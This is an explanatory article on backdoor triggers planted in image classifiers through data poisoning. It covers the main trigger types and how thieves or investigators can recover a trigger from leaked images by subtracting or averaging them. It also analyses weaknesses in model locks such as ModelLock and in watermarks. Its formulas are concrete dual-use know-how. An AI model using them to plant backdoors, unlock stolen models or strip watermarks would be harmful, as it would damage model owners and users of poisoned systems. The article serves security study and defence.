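# Recovering backdoor triggers from leaked data, and how much secrecy a trigger can give

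## What is a backdoor trigger, and who needs it to stay secret?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries a particular change, called the trigger. The trigger may be a coloured square in the corner of a photograph, a faint image laid over the whole photograph, a colour filter, or an odd phrase in a sentence. Security researchers also use the term "trojan". *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on the subject, defines a trojan as a backdoor that makes a neural network behave in a specific way when its input contains a specific trigger.

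Most published backdoors enter a model through its training data. An image classifier learns from labeled images, and anyone who alters some of these examples can teach it an extra rule alongside its real task. The altered examples are called poisoned data. Both attackers and owners who want to mark or lock their own models use poisoned data, and their schemes work as intended only while outsiders do not know the trigger.

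### A digit with one bright pixel

In *BadNets* (2017), one of the founding papers on the attack, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built a small example from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their simplest trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which they had checked was always dark in the original images. They picked training images at random and added a copy of each with that pixel lit and the label increased by one, so a 3 with the bright pixel was labelled "4". Then they trained an ordinary network on the enlarged set.

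Training adjusts a network's weights until its answers fit the labels. Here the training set contains an image of a 3 labeled "3" and a copy labeled "4" that differs only in one bright corner pixel. To fit both labels, the network has to read the digit as usual and shift its answer when that pixel is bright. Gu and colleagues found filters in the network's first layer that seemed to do nothing but detect the trigger. The trained network gave the attacker's label on more than 99% of triggered digits. Its average error on ordinary digits was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network without the backdoor, so a buyer who tests the model on ordinary digits will not notice the backdoor.

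The share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears is the attack success rate. For a backdoor with one target label $t$, a model $f$ and $N$ triggered test images $x'_i$,

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x'_i) = t],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the model answers $t$ and 0 if it does not. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, also measured the success rate with a wrong trigger. An effective attack, on their definition, should score 0% there.

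An attacker can plant a backdoor without falsifying any labels. In *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) added a faint signal to images in the target class and left every label alone. The network learned to treat the signal as evidence for that class. Someone looking through the training set would find no image that contradicts its label, but the attacker has to alter many images. In their digit experiments, the attack weakened quickly when they altered less than 20% of the target class, whereas they say attacks with false labels need 1 to 4% of samples.

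### Five ways to change an image

A trigger is a function. It takes an ordinary image $x$ and returns a triggered image $x'$:

$$x' = T_{\tau}(x;\, p,\, \theta).$$

Someone who wants to reproduce a trigger needs to know its type, pattern and parameters. The trigger type $\tau$ is the family of changes it belongs to. The trigger pattern $p$ is its content, such as the pixels of an overlay. The trigger parameters $\theta$ are adjustable settings such as position, size or strength. They don't need to know what share of the training data carries the trigger, because that doesn't affect how to make a triggered image.

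A patch replaces a small region and leaves the rest alone:

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p.$$

The mask $m$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside it, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The bright corner pixel is the smallest possible patch. In a more realistic test, Gu and colleagues used a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, which made a traffic-sign detector read stop signs as speed-limit signs. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) varied the size, position and colour of such patches in *SoK*, an evaluation of how trigger design affects success.

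A blended overlay mixes a second picture into the whole image:

$$x' = (1-a)x + ap.$$

The blending ratio $a$ runs from 0, where the overlay is absent, to 1, where it hides the image. Chen and colleagues used a Hello Kitty cartoon and a square of random noise as overlays. They also pointed out that an attacker can keep $a$ low in the poisoned data, which a person might inspect, and raise it when using the backdoor, because success rises with $a$. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020) describes both patches and overlays with a single formula that has a mask and a transparency setting. Full opacity inside a small mask gives a patch, and partial opacity everywhere gives an overlay.

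A sinusoid adds a wave of brightness across the image. For the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ of an image $w$ columns wide,

$$x'(i,j) = x(i,j) + \Delta \sin(2\pi j f / w).$$

The added pattern is the same in every row of the image, so it forms soft vertical stripes. The strength $\Delta$ sets their contrast, and the frequency $f$ sets how many fit across the picture. On traffic signs, Barni and colleagues used $\Delta = 20$ and $f = 6$, and judged the stripes almost invisible.

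A warp adds nothing. It moves the pixels that are already there:

$$x' = W(x, M).$$

For every point of the new image, the field $M$ contains a small displacement, which the warping function $W$ uses to find where in the old image to take the colour from. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) generates the field from a coarse grid of $k \times k$ control points, each with a random horizontal and vertical shift. It rescales the shifts to a chosen strength $s$, interpolates smoothly between the points to cover the full image, and clips any displacement that would reach beyond the border. With $k = 4$ and $s = 0.5$, the values in the paper's main experiments, the distortion is nearly impossible to see. In the paper's inspection test, people misjudged 28% of the images when the trigger was a warp, and less than 8% for each of the four older trigger types tested.

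A fixed filter passes the whole image through a ready-made photographic effect:

$$x' = g(x).$$

Here $g$ might be an Instagram filter that turns the picture black and white or sepia. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) notes that, unlike a patch, a filter alters every part of the image and changes each pixel in a way that depends on the image underneath. For example, a red square is the same on every photograph, but the change made by a sepia filter varies from one photograph to the next.

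Text models have triggers too, usually a word or short phrase in the input. Reese and colleagues give "mercury laboratory thermometer" as an example. A newer type of trigger is the prompted edit, in which an image generator restyles a picture according to a written instruction. It matters mostly for model locks.

### Three holders of the secret

An attacker wants sole use of the backdoor. Chen and colleagues compare the trigger to the password in a traditional software backdoor, which keeps other intruders out because only the attacker knows it.

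To mark a model, its owner trains it to give a distinctive answer to inputs that contain the trigger, and later tests suspected copies for that answer. Marking a dataset lets its owner test in the same way whether a model was trained on it. *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Model and Dataset Intelligence* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of such schemes, lists secrecy among the general requirements because an adversary who can find a mark can tamper with it.

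An owner can also lock a model so that it works only when the trigger is present. In *ModelLock*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2024) train a model to work on images edited with a secret text prompt and to fail on ordinary ones. A thief who learns how to make the edit can use the model, so the lock protects it only while the trigger stays secret.

### What can leak, and how

The smallest leak is a set of images edited to contain the trigger, without the originals for comparison. A locked model needs the trigger on every input, so if it runs on someone else's server, each legitimate query leaves an edited image there. An owner who edits private photographs at home and uploads only the edited versions to a training service exposes many such images at once. An attacker exposes them by using the backdoor, since a triggered input that reaches a logged system stays in the log, where investigators can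 look for it after an incident.

A paired leak exposes the same image with and without the trigger. Common poisoning methods produce these pairs by default. Gu and colleagues added triggered copies to the training set and did not describe removing the originals. Truong and colleagues state that they keep the clean versions of their poisoned images in the dataset, under their true labels. Even if the leak doesn't include the originals, anyone can download them and match them to the triggered copies if the owner or attacker started from a public collection such as MNIST.

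The whole training set may leak, along with its labels. Sometimes the attacker publishes the poisoned data as part of the attack. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes how dataset builders collect material from anonymous and unverified sources on the web, where an outsider can leave corrupted examples for the collecting software to pick up. Everyone who downloads the dataset then has the poisoned data. A private training set is exposed to the outside service that trains on it, to insiders, and to intruders. Reese and colleagues report that researchers at the security firm Wiz used misconfigurations in SAP's AI platform to reach customers' private AI files, and found similar weaknesses at Hugging Face, a widely used host for models.

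The model may leak without any data. White-box access means having the weights and architecture, which a person can get legitimately, by downloading a public model or buying one, or by theft. Gao and colleagues worry that an outside training service could sell a client's finished model to a competitor. *Authority Backdoor* (2025), a more recent locking scheme, assumes that the thief has a complete copy of the model file and lacks only the hardware that produces the trigger. Black-box access, in which a customer sends inputs and sees answers, exposes less, but Jiang and colleagues note that customers can use the answers to train an imitation.

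Several of these leaks can happen at once. They normally do with an outside training service, because it holds the data, the labels and the finished weights. An insider at the owner's company may have the same access. The victim of an attack often has much less. Someone who downloads a backdoored model may never see its training data, but someone who trained on a poisoned public dataset has both the data and the model.

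### Which part is the key?

Cryptographers usually judge a secret of this kind by Kerckhoffs's principle, a standard assumption under which the designer assumes that the opponent knows the method and that only the key is secret. Methods are hard to keep secret because they appear in papers and software, and former employees remember them. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, applies the principle to backdoors by treating the training procedure as public and keeping secret only the verifier, the rule inside the backdoored model that determines whether an input carries the trigger.

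Of the three unknowns, the trigger type counts as public under this principle. Every type described above comes from published work, Nguyen and Tran released their code, and a searcher who does not know which type to expect can try them in turn. The pattern and the parameters make up the key, and the types differ a good deal in how much these keep secret.

| Trigger type | Pattern still secret | Parameters still secret |
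|---|---|---|
| Patch | the pixels of the patch | position, size |
| Blended overlay | the pixels of the overlay | blending ratio |
| Sinusoid | none, the formula fixes the shape | strength, frequency |
| Warp | the random shifts of the control points | grid size, strength |
| Fixed filter | none | which filter, and its settings if it has any |

Whether a parameter adds much to the key depends on how closely an input must match it to activate the backdoor. The trigger's strength often adds little. Barni and colleagues trained a digit classifier with a faint brightness ramp of strength 30 in 30% of the images of the digit 7. Adding the same ramp at strength 30 to other digits made the classifier read 49% of them as 7s. At strength 80 it misread 87%, so an outsider who guessed far too high would have done better than one who guessed the correct strength.

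Training can make a backdoored model respond only to a more exact trigger. Nguyen and Tran added training images that had deliberately wrong warps but kept their true labels. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs, the resulting classifier gave the attacker's chosen label for 99.55% of images with the secret warp, and the correct label for 93.55% of images with a randomly disturbed version of it. Reese and colleagues describe similar models that react to a patch only in one place, or only when it is red, so position or colour is part of the key.

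ModelLock is harder to classify because Gao and colleagues call the text prompt the key, but also write that unlocking requires the prompt, the right image generator and the right editing settings. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, we assume that attackers know the general method of editing images with a generator. The specific generator and settings can count towards the key only if the owner chose them privately, and they add secrecy only to the extent that they are hard to guess. The main ModelLock experiments used InstructPix2Pix, a published model.

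A fixed image filter contains the least secret information of any trigger. *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists Gotham, Nashville, Kelvin, Lomo and Toaster as the popular Instagram filters that could serve as triggers. If the trigger is one of these with its standard settings, the only secret is which of the five it is.

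## Why did the designers of a model lock reject ordinary triggers?

When Gao and colleagues developed ModelLock, they tested the Nashville filter, patches, a blended overlay and a warp as triggers. They argued against all of these, largely because they thought a thief could recover them too easily. Nashville still worked almost as well as their own method on one of their two test networks, and the overlay locked both networks more tightly than their method did.

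### How ModelLock works

ModelLock is meant for an owner who fine-tunes a public image model on private photographs. A watermark could help the owner prove a theft afterwards, but the thief would still have a working model.

The owner first chooses a text prompt as the key. Gao and colleagues suggest showing a few training images to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023 that can read images, and asking it for about five painting styles and five objects that have little to do with the pictures. The owner then turns one suggestion into an editing instruction. In the main experiments, the style key was "with oil pastel" and the object key was "with baseball in the background".

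Next, the owner picks 95% of the training images at random and edits them with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that makes a picture by removing noise in steps. If $G(x, \text{key prompt})$ is the generator's version of image $x$, the edited training image is

$$x' = (1-\gamma)\,x + \gamma\, G(x, \text{key prompt}).$$

This is the formula for a blended overlay, with the generator's output in place of the fixed second picture, so the change differs from one photograph to the next. Raising the blending ratio $\gamma$ lowers the finished model's accuracy on ordinary images much more than its accuracy on edited ones. The generator takes only five denoising steps, which keeps the picture close to the original and reduces the compute needed for editing.

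The edited images keep their true labels, while the other 5% stay unedited and get a wrong label. For a classifier, the wrong label is a new class that the owner adds, so every unedited training image has the same label, whatever it shows.

The owner then fine-tunes the model $f$ on the merged set by adjusting its weights $\theta$ to minimise two errors together:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y')\in D_L}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x),\, y'\big) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{(x',\,y)\in D_E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y\big).$$

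The loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as the model's answer moves away from the label. $D_L$ contains the unedited images with the wrong label $y'$, and $D_E$ contains the edited images with their true labels $y$. The first term trains the model to fail on ordinary images, and the second trains it to do the real task on edited ones. To do well on both, the network has to detect whether an image has the edit. Training draws its batches from the merged set, so only about one image in twenty trains the lock.

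### What the lock does to accuracy

A locked model's locked accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary images, and its unlocked accuracy is its accuracy on images with the right trigger. Gao and colleagues measured both on five collections of photographs, using four pretrained networks with the style key and with the object key. They reported an average locked accuracy of 5.72%, although the figures in their results table average 6.0%. The average unlocked accuracy was 92.28%, less than two points below the 93.94% average for ordinary fine-tuning.

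Some locked networks score worse than random guessing. One scored 0.00% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, where guessing among the ten classes would score 10%. It had learned to put ordinary images in the extra class, which is never the right answer. A thief who tried the model would soon notice that something was wrong.

The lock was weakest on Pets, a collection of photographs of cat and dog breeds. When locked with the oil pastel key, the same network scored 15.07% on ordinary pet photographs, compared with 0.32% on cars and 0.16% on food. When locked with the baseball key, it scored 37.97% on pets, and another network scored 48.52%, so a thief could identify the breed in almost half of the photographs without the key.

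Results on other tasks were also uneven. On street scenes, the lock cut an object detector's average precision, a score from 0 to 1, from 0.438 to 0.005, but the right key restored it only to 0.388. For chest X-rays, the measure was AUROC, on which random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Locking reduced it from 0.840 to 0.702 in one network and from 0.844 to 0.621 in another. Gao and colleagues consider a fall of 0.1 an effective lock for this task, but at 0.702 the locked model still ranks an X-ray with a given disease above one without it about 70% of the time.

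They also compared 20 style prompts and 50 object prompts on Pets. Style prompts generally did better, especially those that named a painting technique or an artist. Adding an object related to the subject, such as a koala behind a cat, locked the model more tightly than adding an unrelated one such as a bow tie, but it also lowered the unlocked accuracy.

### The same recipe with ordinary triggers

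To compare ModelLock with older triggers, Gao and colleagues kept the same training recipe and changed only the image edit used as the trigger. They applied the trigger to 95% of the Pets training images, with true labels, and left the other 5% unedited, with the wrong label. They tried patches of three sizes, a Hello Kitty overlay blended at a ratio of 0.2, a warp with a 32-by-32 grid of control points, and the Nashville filter. They used two networks, a vision transformer pretrained with MAE and a ResNet-50 pretrained with SimCLR.

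| Trigger | MAE, unlocked | MAE, locked | SimCLR, unlocked | SimCLR, locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, size 5 | 92.64% | 92.64% | 85.17% | 85.17% |
| Patch, size 20 | 92.61% | 92.70% | 85.06% | 84.71% |
| Patch, size 50 | 92.70% | 90.52% | 85.53% | 83.07% |
| Blended overlay | 91.39% | 5.42% | 86.45% | 7.00% |
| Warp | 91.82% | 87.57% | 84.74% | 60.94% |
| Nashville filter | 92.83% | 21.37% | 86.59% | 12.97% |
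| ModelLock, oil pastel | 92.12% | 15.07% | 85.45% | 11.26% |

Patches barely locked the models. With the smallest patch, both networks were exactly as accurate on plain images as on patched ones. The networks probably ignored the patch and treated the mislabeled images as noise, which adds little error when only one image in twenty has a wrong label.

An earlier scheme, M-LOCK, shows that patches can work with a different mix of training data. In *Automatically Lock Your Neural Networks When You're Away*, Ren, Wu and colleagues (2021) added a small pattern of bright pixels to the corner of half the training images and kept their true labels. They left the other half unpatched and gave those images wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, when all the wrong labels were the same class, the model's accuracy was 89.47% with the patch and 10.20% without it, compared with 89.76% for an ordinary network. When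 they instead changed each unpatched image's label to the next class in the list, accuracy without the patch fell to 1.48%.

The two studies used different networks and images, so the mix of edited and plain images may not explain the whole difference. But Gao and colleagues found that the mix also matters for their own method. Locked accuracy climbed quickly once edited images reached about 95% of the mix, because few plain images were left to train the lock. A mix that works for a change of style across the whole picture may contain far too few plain images for a small patch.

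Jiang and colleagues warn that M-LOCK's way of changing the model's decisions can easily reduce accuracy, as it did on German traffic signs. An ordinary network scored 98.21%, but the model locked with a single wrong class scored only 86.31% with the patch. Using random wrong labels preserved more accuracy, at 96.29%, but the model still classified 49.36% of signs without the patch correctly.

A patch can also open a lock that involves no poisoned data. *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) locks a finished model by editing a small number of its weights. One edit adds a disruptor, which corrupts the model's internal signals. Another adds a detector, which responds strongly to a specially made patch in the corner of the image and turns the disruptor off. The unlocked models performed about as well as the originals. Since patches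 can lock a model well, any argument against them has to be about how easily a thief can find them.

### The argument from leaked images

Gao and colleagues object to patches and cartoon overlays because people can see them. A thief who gets a few edited images will notice the patch or cartoon and can copy it onto other pictures. Ren and colleagues concede that their own corner patterns are easy to see and suggest hiding them with steganography, which conceals one message inside another. If an overlay is too faint to see, a thief may still be able to compute it from a set of leaked images.

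The warp and the filter leave no fixed picture to copy, but Gao and colleagues object that these triggers have too few adjustable settings. An owner with many customers may want to give each a different key, and a handful of settings doesn't provide many keys. Gao and colleagues also write that a thief who knows the trigger type can easily recover the settings by grid search, trying every combination of a finite set of values and keeping the one that scores best.

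They argue this but report no grid-search experiment. The argument is convincing for Nashville, because a thief can try all the popular filters in a few minutes. It is weaker for the warp, because a thief who found the right grid size and strength would still not know the random shifts. A 32-by-32 grid has 2,048 of these, one horizontal and one vertical per point.

The objection also applies to part of ModelLock. A thief could search in the same way for its blending ratio, number of denoising steps and two guidance scales (which control how closely the generator follows the prompt and the original picture). ModelLock also uses a secret prompt, so its advantage over a filter depends mostly on how hard the prompt is to guess.

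Yupei Liu, Jinyuan Jia and Neil Gong developed another lock, FMLock, at about the same time as ModelLock. As Gao and colleagues describe it, the owner adds a pattern of random noise to the training images, and the model learns to behave differently when the noise is present. A thief couldn't guess the noise, but it is the same in every leaked image. Gao and colleagues regard the single shared pattern as a weakness, and argue that edits that vary from image to image resist attack better. ModelLock's edits do vary, but the secret behind them is a short phrase in plain English, which is easier to guess than random noise.

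### How hard is the prompt to guess?

Gao and colleagues tested this on the Pets dataset. They assumed that the thief has the locked model, knows the public generator and its settings, and lacks only the prompt. In the simplest test, the thief had seen no edited images and tried five kinds of guess: adding a random object, changing the style, making an ordinary photo adjustment, leaving the prompt empty, and typing a meaningless string.

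Against the style lock, these guesses gave 62.82% accuracy on average. That is nearly 30 points lower than with the right prompt, but far above the 15.07% that a style-locked model scored on unedited pet photographs in the main experiments. Object locks were even easier to open. Blind guesses may work because the generator leaves similar traces on any picture it processes, whatever the prompt. If so, the network learned to respond partly to those traces, and a thief can produce them by running the same generator.

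To counter this, Gao and colleagues recommend changing the generator with LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. LoRA is a cheap way to customise a large network. It leaves an existing weight matrix $W$ alone and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

For example, a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns contains a million numbers. If $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, the two together contain only 16,000. This makes LoRA files small and easy to share. Many give an image generator a particular style.

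The average for blind guesses fell to 6.46% when the owner's generator had LoRA weights unknown to the thief. The thief was then running a different generator from the owner, so the drop fits the idea that the generator's traces are responsible for much of the unlocking.

How secret the LoRA weights are depends on where the owner gets them. Gao and colleagues recommend downloading ready-made weights from Hugging Face or Civitai, a similar website. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, we assume the thief knows this recommendation too. The thief can download files from the same websites and test them one at a time, so the only secret is which file the owner chose. An owner who trained new LoRA weights and kept them private would be better protected, because the thief couldn't download them.

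### Ten leaked images

In a stronger attack, the thief has ten edited images. Gao and colleagues chose them at random from the edited dataset, showed them to GPT-4V and asked it to suggest prompts that might unlock the model. They tested five suggestions against the lock made with the public generator and five against the lock made with LoRA.

| Suggested edit, abridged | Generator used for the lock | Accuracy unlocked |
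|---|---|---|
| More texture and fur detail | public | 60.53% |
| Soft, dreamy filter | public | 79.31% |
| Sharper facial features | public | 63.21% |
| Vibrant light and saturation | public | 68.03% |
| Painting-like effect | public | 71.30% |
| Dreamlike texture | with LoRA | 30.25% |
| Saturation with a surreal touch | with LoRA | 7.93% |
| Oil painting effect | with LoRA | 7.69% |
| Abstract colour infusion | with LoRA | 61.30% |
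| Pastel and neon colour blend | with LoRA | 78.79% |

A thief who can test guesses would try all five prompts and keep the best, which unlocks 79.31% with the public generator and 78.79% with LoRA. By that measure, LoRA made almost no difference. Gao and colleagues instead present the averages, 68.48% for the public generator and 37.19% with LoRA, as evidence that the lock is robust. LoRA did make good guesses rarer, but that matters little when guesses are so easy to test.

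The wording of a prompt did not reliably predict how well it worked. "Painting-like effect" seems closer to oil pastel than "soft, dreamy filter" does, but it unlocked less. With LoRA, an oil painting effect was the worst of the five. The thief therefore needs some way to score the guesses.

Identifying the best guess should not be difficult. Gao and colleagues assume that the thief wants the model for the same task as its owner, so the thief will probably have some labeled photographs or be able to label a few. With 100 of them, a measured accuracy near 79% has a standard error of about four points, which is small enough to tell the best LoRA guess from the next best, at 61.30%. The thief may not need labels, because the locked model assigns ordinary photographs to the extra class and the thief could look for an edit that stops this.

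At 79% accuracy, the stolen model gets about one pet in five wrong, compared with one in thirteen for someone with the right prompt. Whether it is worth stealing depends on how good a model the thief could train alone.

Five guesses is also a very small search. A thief could give the scores to the model that suggested the prompts and ask it for better ones, and could now use a much stronger model than GPT-4V. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks need study, and mention Monte Carlo optimisation (a search guided by random trials) and repeated rounds of guessing. They also concede that there are not many well-known styles. An owner who follows their recipe makes guessing even easier by asking GPT-4V for a list of styles, because a thief can ask it for the same list.

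### Prompts that nobody could guess

An owner can avoid guessable phrases by using a meaningless string as the prompt. Gao and colleagues tried two such keys on Pets, a 13-character string and an instruction to put a similar string in the background. If the owner picks 13 characters at random from the 94 symbols on a standard keyboard, there are more than $10^{25}$ possible strings.

These keys locked the models poorly. With the bare string as the key, the MAE model still scored 58.60% on ordinary images, and with the string in the background it scored 52.74%. The SimCLR model scored 25.16% and 32.03% with the same two keys. Unlocked accuracy stayed close to that of the oil pastel lock in every case.

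The generator responds to the string with a change too slight for people to notice, rather than by writing the characters on the picture. Gao and colleagues argue that a thief who sees the edited images will therefore struggle to work out the prompt. But the change is also hard for the network to detect, so it often treats an ordinary image as an edited one. The oil pastel edit is easier for the network to detect, but its prompt is also easier to guess.

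These keys may also be less secret than the number of possible strings suggests. A thief needs only a string that makes the generator change pictures in a similar way to the owner's string. If many strings produce nearly the same faint edit, any of them may open the lock. Gao and colleagues tested wrong prompts against style and object locks, but not against locks made with meaningless strings.

### What a training service would have

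An outside training service receives the whole edited dataset, which is far more than a leak of ten images. It also receives the 5% of images that the owner left unedited, and can pick them out because they all have the extra label. These are different photographs from the edited ones, so they don't form a paired leak. Gao and colleagues say that working out the prompt without pairs is difficult because there are so many possible texts.

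The service may not need the prompt. It could delete the unedited images, which are the 5% with the extra label, and fine-tune the same public model on the edited ones, which have their true labels. Nothing in that training would teach the new model to fail on ordinary photographs. Gao and colleagues did not report this attack, but they found that the lock weakens rapidly as the share of unedited images shrinks. A model trained without any might work well on ordinary photographs, especially since the edits are mild.

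Independent tests of ModelLock are hard to find. Sutton and colleagues mention it among earlier locks but do not attack it. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI*, describe it as a lock on image generators, although ModelLock's experiments locked classifiers, detectors and segmentation models. They call model locking a small family of methods, much less developed than methods for proving ownership after a theft.

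Several newer locks don't put a key in the input. In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), the key is a small set of the model's weights, and the model is unusable until someone restores their correct values. *LLA* (2025) puts the key in the hardware that runs the model, where it controls how the chip rearranges intermediate values. *Locket* (2025), which locks selected abilities of a language model, has no secret credential to leak or steal. With any of these locks, a thief who obtained the training images would learn nothing about how to unlock the model.

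## How can a trigger be read off leaked images?

A searcher who has the same picture with and without the trigger can often find the trigger by subtracting one from the other. A searcher who has only pictures with the trigger has to average many of them. If a few poisoned images are scattered through a large clean collection, the searcher must find them first. The arithmetic is the same whether the searcher is a thief trying to open a model lock or an investigator studying an attack.

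### The same image with and without the trigger

The simplest case is a trigger that adds a fixed pattern $v$, such as a sinusoid, to every image. Subtracting the original $x$ from the triggered copy $x' = x + v$ gives $v$, apart from small errors due to rounding and clipping. Image files store brightness in whole grey levels from 0 to 255, so rounding can shift each pixel by up to half a level. Clipping can cause a larger error. For example, a stripe that should raise a pixel from 245 to 265 can raise it only to 255, so the subtraction gives 10 instead of 20. A second pair of images can supply the correct value if its original is dark enough at that pixel to avoid clipping.

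Patches are just as easy to recover. The pixels that differ between the two copies show where the patch is, and the triggered copy shows what is in it.

For a blended overlay, subtraction gives $x' - x = a(p - x)$, which mixes the overlay $p$ with the photograph and leaves the blending ratio $a$ unknown. Two pairs are enough to separate them. At any one pixel,

$$x'_1 - x'_2 = (1-a)(x_1 - x_2),$$

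because the overlay contributes the same amount to both triggered images and cancels. Suppose a pixel has the values 100 and 50 in two originals, and 120 and 80 in the triggered copies. The gap has shrunk from 50 to 40, so $1-a = 0.8$ and the ratio is 0.2. The overlay's own value at that pixel is then $(120 - 0.8 \times 100)/0.2 = 200$. Every pixel gives a separate estimate of the same ratio, so a searcher who combines thousands of them gets it almost exactly. The overlay is a little less exact, because dividing by 0.2 turns a rounding error of half a grey level into one of 2.5.

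Pairs of original and triggered images can also help recover a warp or a filter, although subtracting one image from the other doesn't give a reusable picture of either. For a warp, a searcher can match each detail in the original to its new place in the triggered copy. This takes several pairs, because clear sky and other flat areas show no movement. If a filter recolours each pixel by a fixed rule, each pair shows how many different colours change, and a few varied photographs will cover most of the rule.

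### Averaging images when the originals are missing

If the leak contains only edited images, averaging many of them can reveal a fixed trigger pattern. The photographs vary at each pixel, but the pattern adds the same amount every time, so the average is a smooth background with the pattern on top. Subtracting the average of similar clean images removes the background.

The spread of values at each pixel can also show which type of trigger was used. A patch that never moves has the same pixels in every image, so the spread there is zero. An added pattern leaves the spread unchanged, apart from clipping. A blended overlay multiplies the spread by $1-a$ everywhere, because blending scales the photograph by that factor and the overlay doesn't vary.

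For example, say that pixels in clean photographs have a standard deviation of 60 grey levels and pixels in the leaked images have one of 48. The blending ratio is

$$a = 1 - \frac{48}{60} = 0.2.$$

The average edited image is 0.8 times the average photograph plus 0.2 times the overlay. Solving for the overlay gives

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\text{edited mean} - 0.8 \times \text{clean mean}}{0.2}.$$

With $N$ images of each kind, the edited mean has a typical error of $48/\sqrt{N}$. The clean mean has an error of $60/\sqrt{N}$, which the factor 0.8 reduces to $48/\sqrt{N}$. Independent errors add as squares, so together they come to about $68/\sqrt{N}$, and dividing by 0.2 gives

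$$\text{error per pixel} \approx \frac{339}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

That is 34 grey levels with 100 images of each kind and 3.4 with 10,000. To make the estimate ten times as accurate, the searcher needs a hundred times as many images.

A rough estimate of the overlay may still be good enough to use. To put the trigger on a new photograph, the searcher blends in the recovered overlay at a ratio of 0.2, which shrinks its errors to a fifth. The resulting picture is off by about 7 grey levels if the overlay was estimated from 100 images, and by less than 1 if it was estimated from 10,000. A mistake in the ratio is also fairly harmless, since it stretches or flattens the overlay's contrast around the average photograph but doesn't change its shape.

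A badly chosen clean collection is a bigger problem. If its average is 5 grey levels too bright at some pixel, the overlay estimate there is off by $0.8 \times 5 / 0.2 = 20$ levels, and adding more images doesn't help. Someone who steals a lock's training set avoids this problem, because the unedited images in it can be identified by their shared label and the owner chose them at random from the same photographs. If the owner built the lock from 10,000 photographs by the ModelLock recipe, but with a fixed overlay at a ratio of 0.2, the thief would have 9,500 edited images and 500 clean ones. The typical error would be 11 grey levels in the overlay and about 2 in a finished picture. Nearly all of that error would come from the small number of clean images.

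### Averaging against watermarks

The most thorough test of averaging comes from research on image watermarks. A watermark is a faint change to an image that a matching detector can recognise, for example to show that the picture came from an image generator. If a scheme adds the same pattern to every image, recovering that pattern is the same statistical problem as recovering a backdoor trigger, although a watermark doesn't switch a model's behaviour.

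Yang, Ci and colleagues (2024), in *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking*, tested averaging on ten image and two audio watermarks. They estimated each image watermark's pattern by averaging between 5 and 5,000 marked images and subtracting the average of the same number of unmarked ones. In the "grey-box" setting, the unmarked images were the originals, as in a paired leak. In the "black-box" setting, they were unrelated pictures from ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. The researchers then subtracted the estimated pattern from 100 marked images and checked whether the detector still worked.

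The table gives the detector's scores before and after this subtraction, with patterns averaged from 5,000 images. For Tree-Ring and RAWatermark the score is AUROC, and for the others it is the share of a hidden message's bits that the detector reads correctly. Random guessing scores 0.5 on both measures.

| Watermark | Pattern | Before | After, unpaired | After, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | largely fixed | 1.000 | 0.241 | 0.259 |
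| RAWatermark | largely fixed | 0.714 | 0.574 | 0.502 |
| DwtDctSvd | largely fixed | 1.000 | 0.572 | 0.317 |
| RoSteALS | largely fixed | 0.994 | 0.244 | 0.238 |
| Gaussian Shading | largely fixed | 0.999 | 0.462 | 0.462 |
| Stable Signature | varies with image | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| RivaGAN | varies with image | 0.973 | 0.967 | 0.973 |
| SSL | varies with image | 0.928 | 0.917 | 0.929 |
| HiDDeN | varies with image | 0.976 | 0.961 | 0.960 |
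| DwtDct | varies with image | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

The attack defeated all five watermarks that use a largely fixed pattern and barely affected the other five. Each experiment took between ten minutes and ten hours on one consumer graphics card.

Paired images gave much cleaner patterns than unpaired ones. Five pairs were enough to reduce RAWatermark's detector to chance level with almost no damage to the images. Without pairs, Yang and colleagues generally needed more than 100 images to avoid visible artefacts.

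Their measurements of image quality, converted to grey levels, also show the effect of a mismatched clean collection. The cleaned DwtDctSvd images differed from the originals by about 33 levels when the pattern came from 5 unpaired images, 12 with 100, 9 with 500 and 11 with 5,000. With paired images, the difference was about 3 levels at every sample size. If sampling error were the only problem, the unpaired figure should have kept falling to around 1. It probably stopped falling because ImageNet photographs look different on average from the pictures that carried the watermark.

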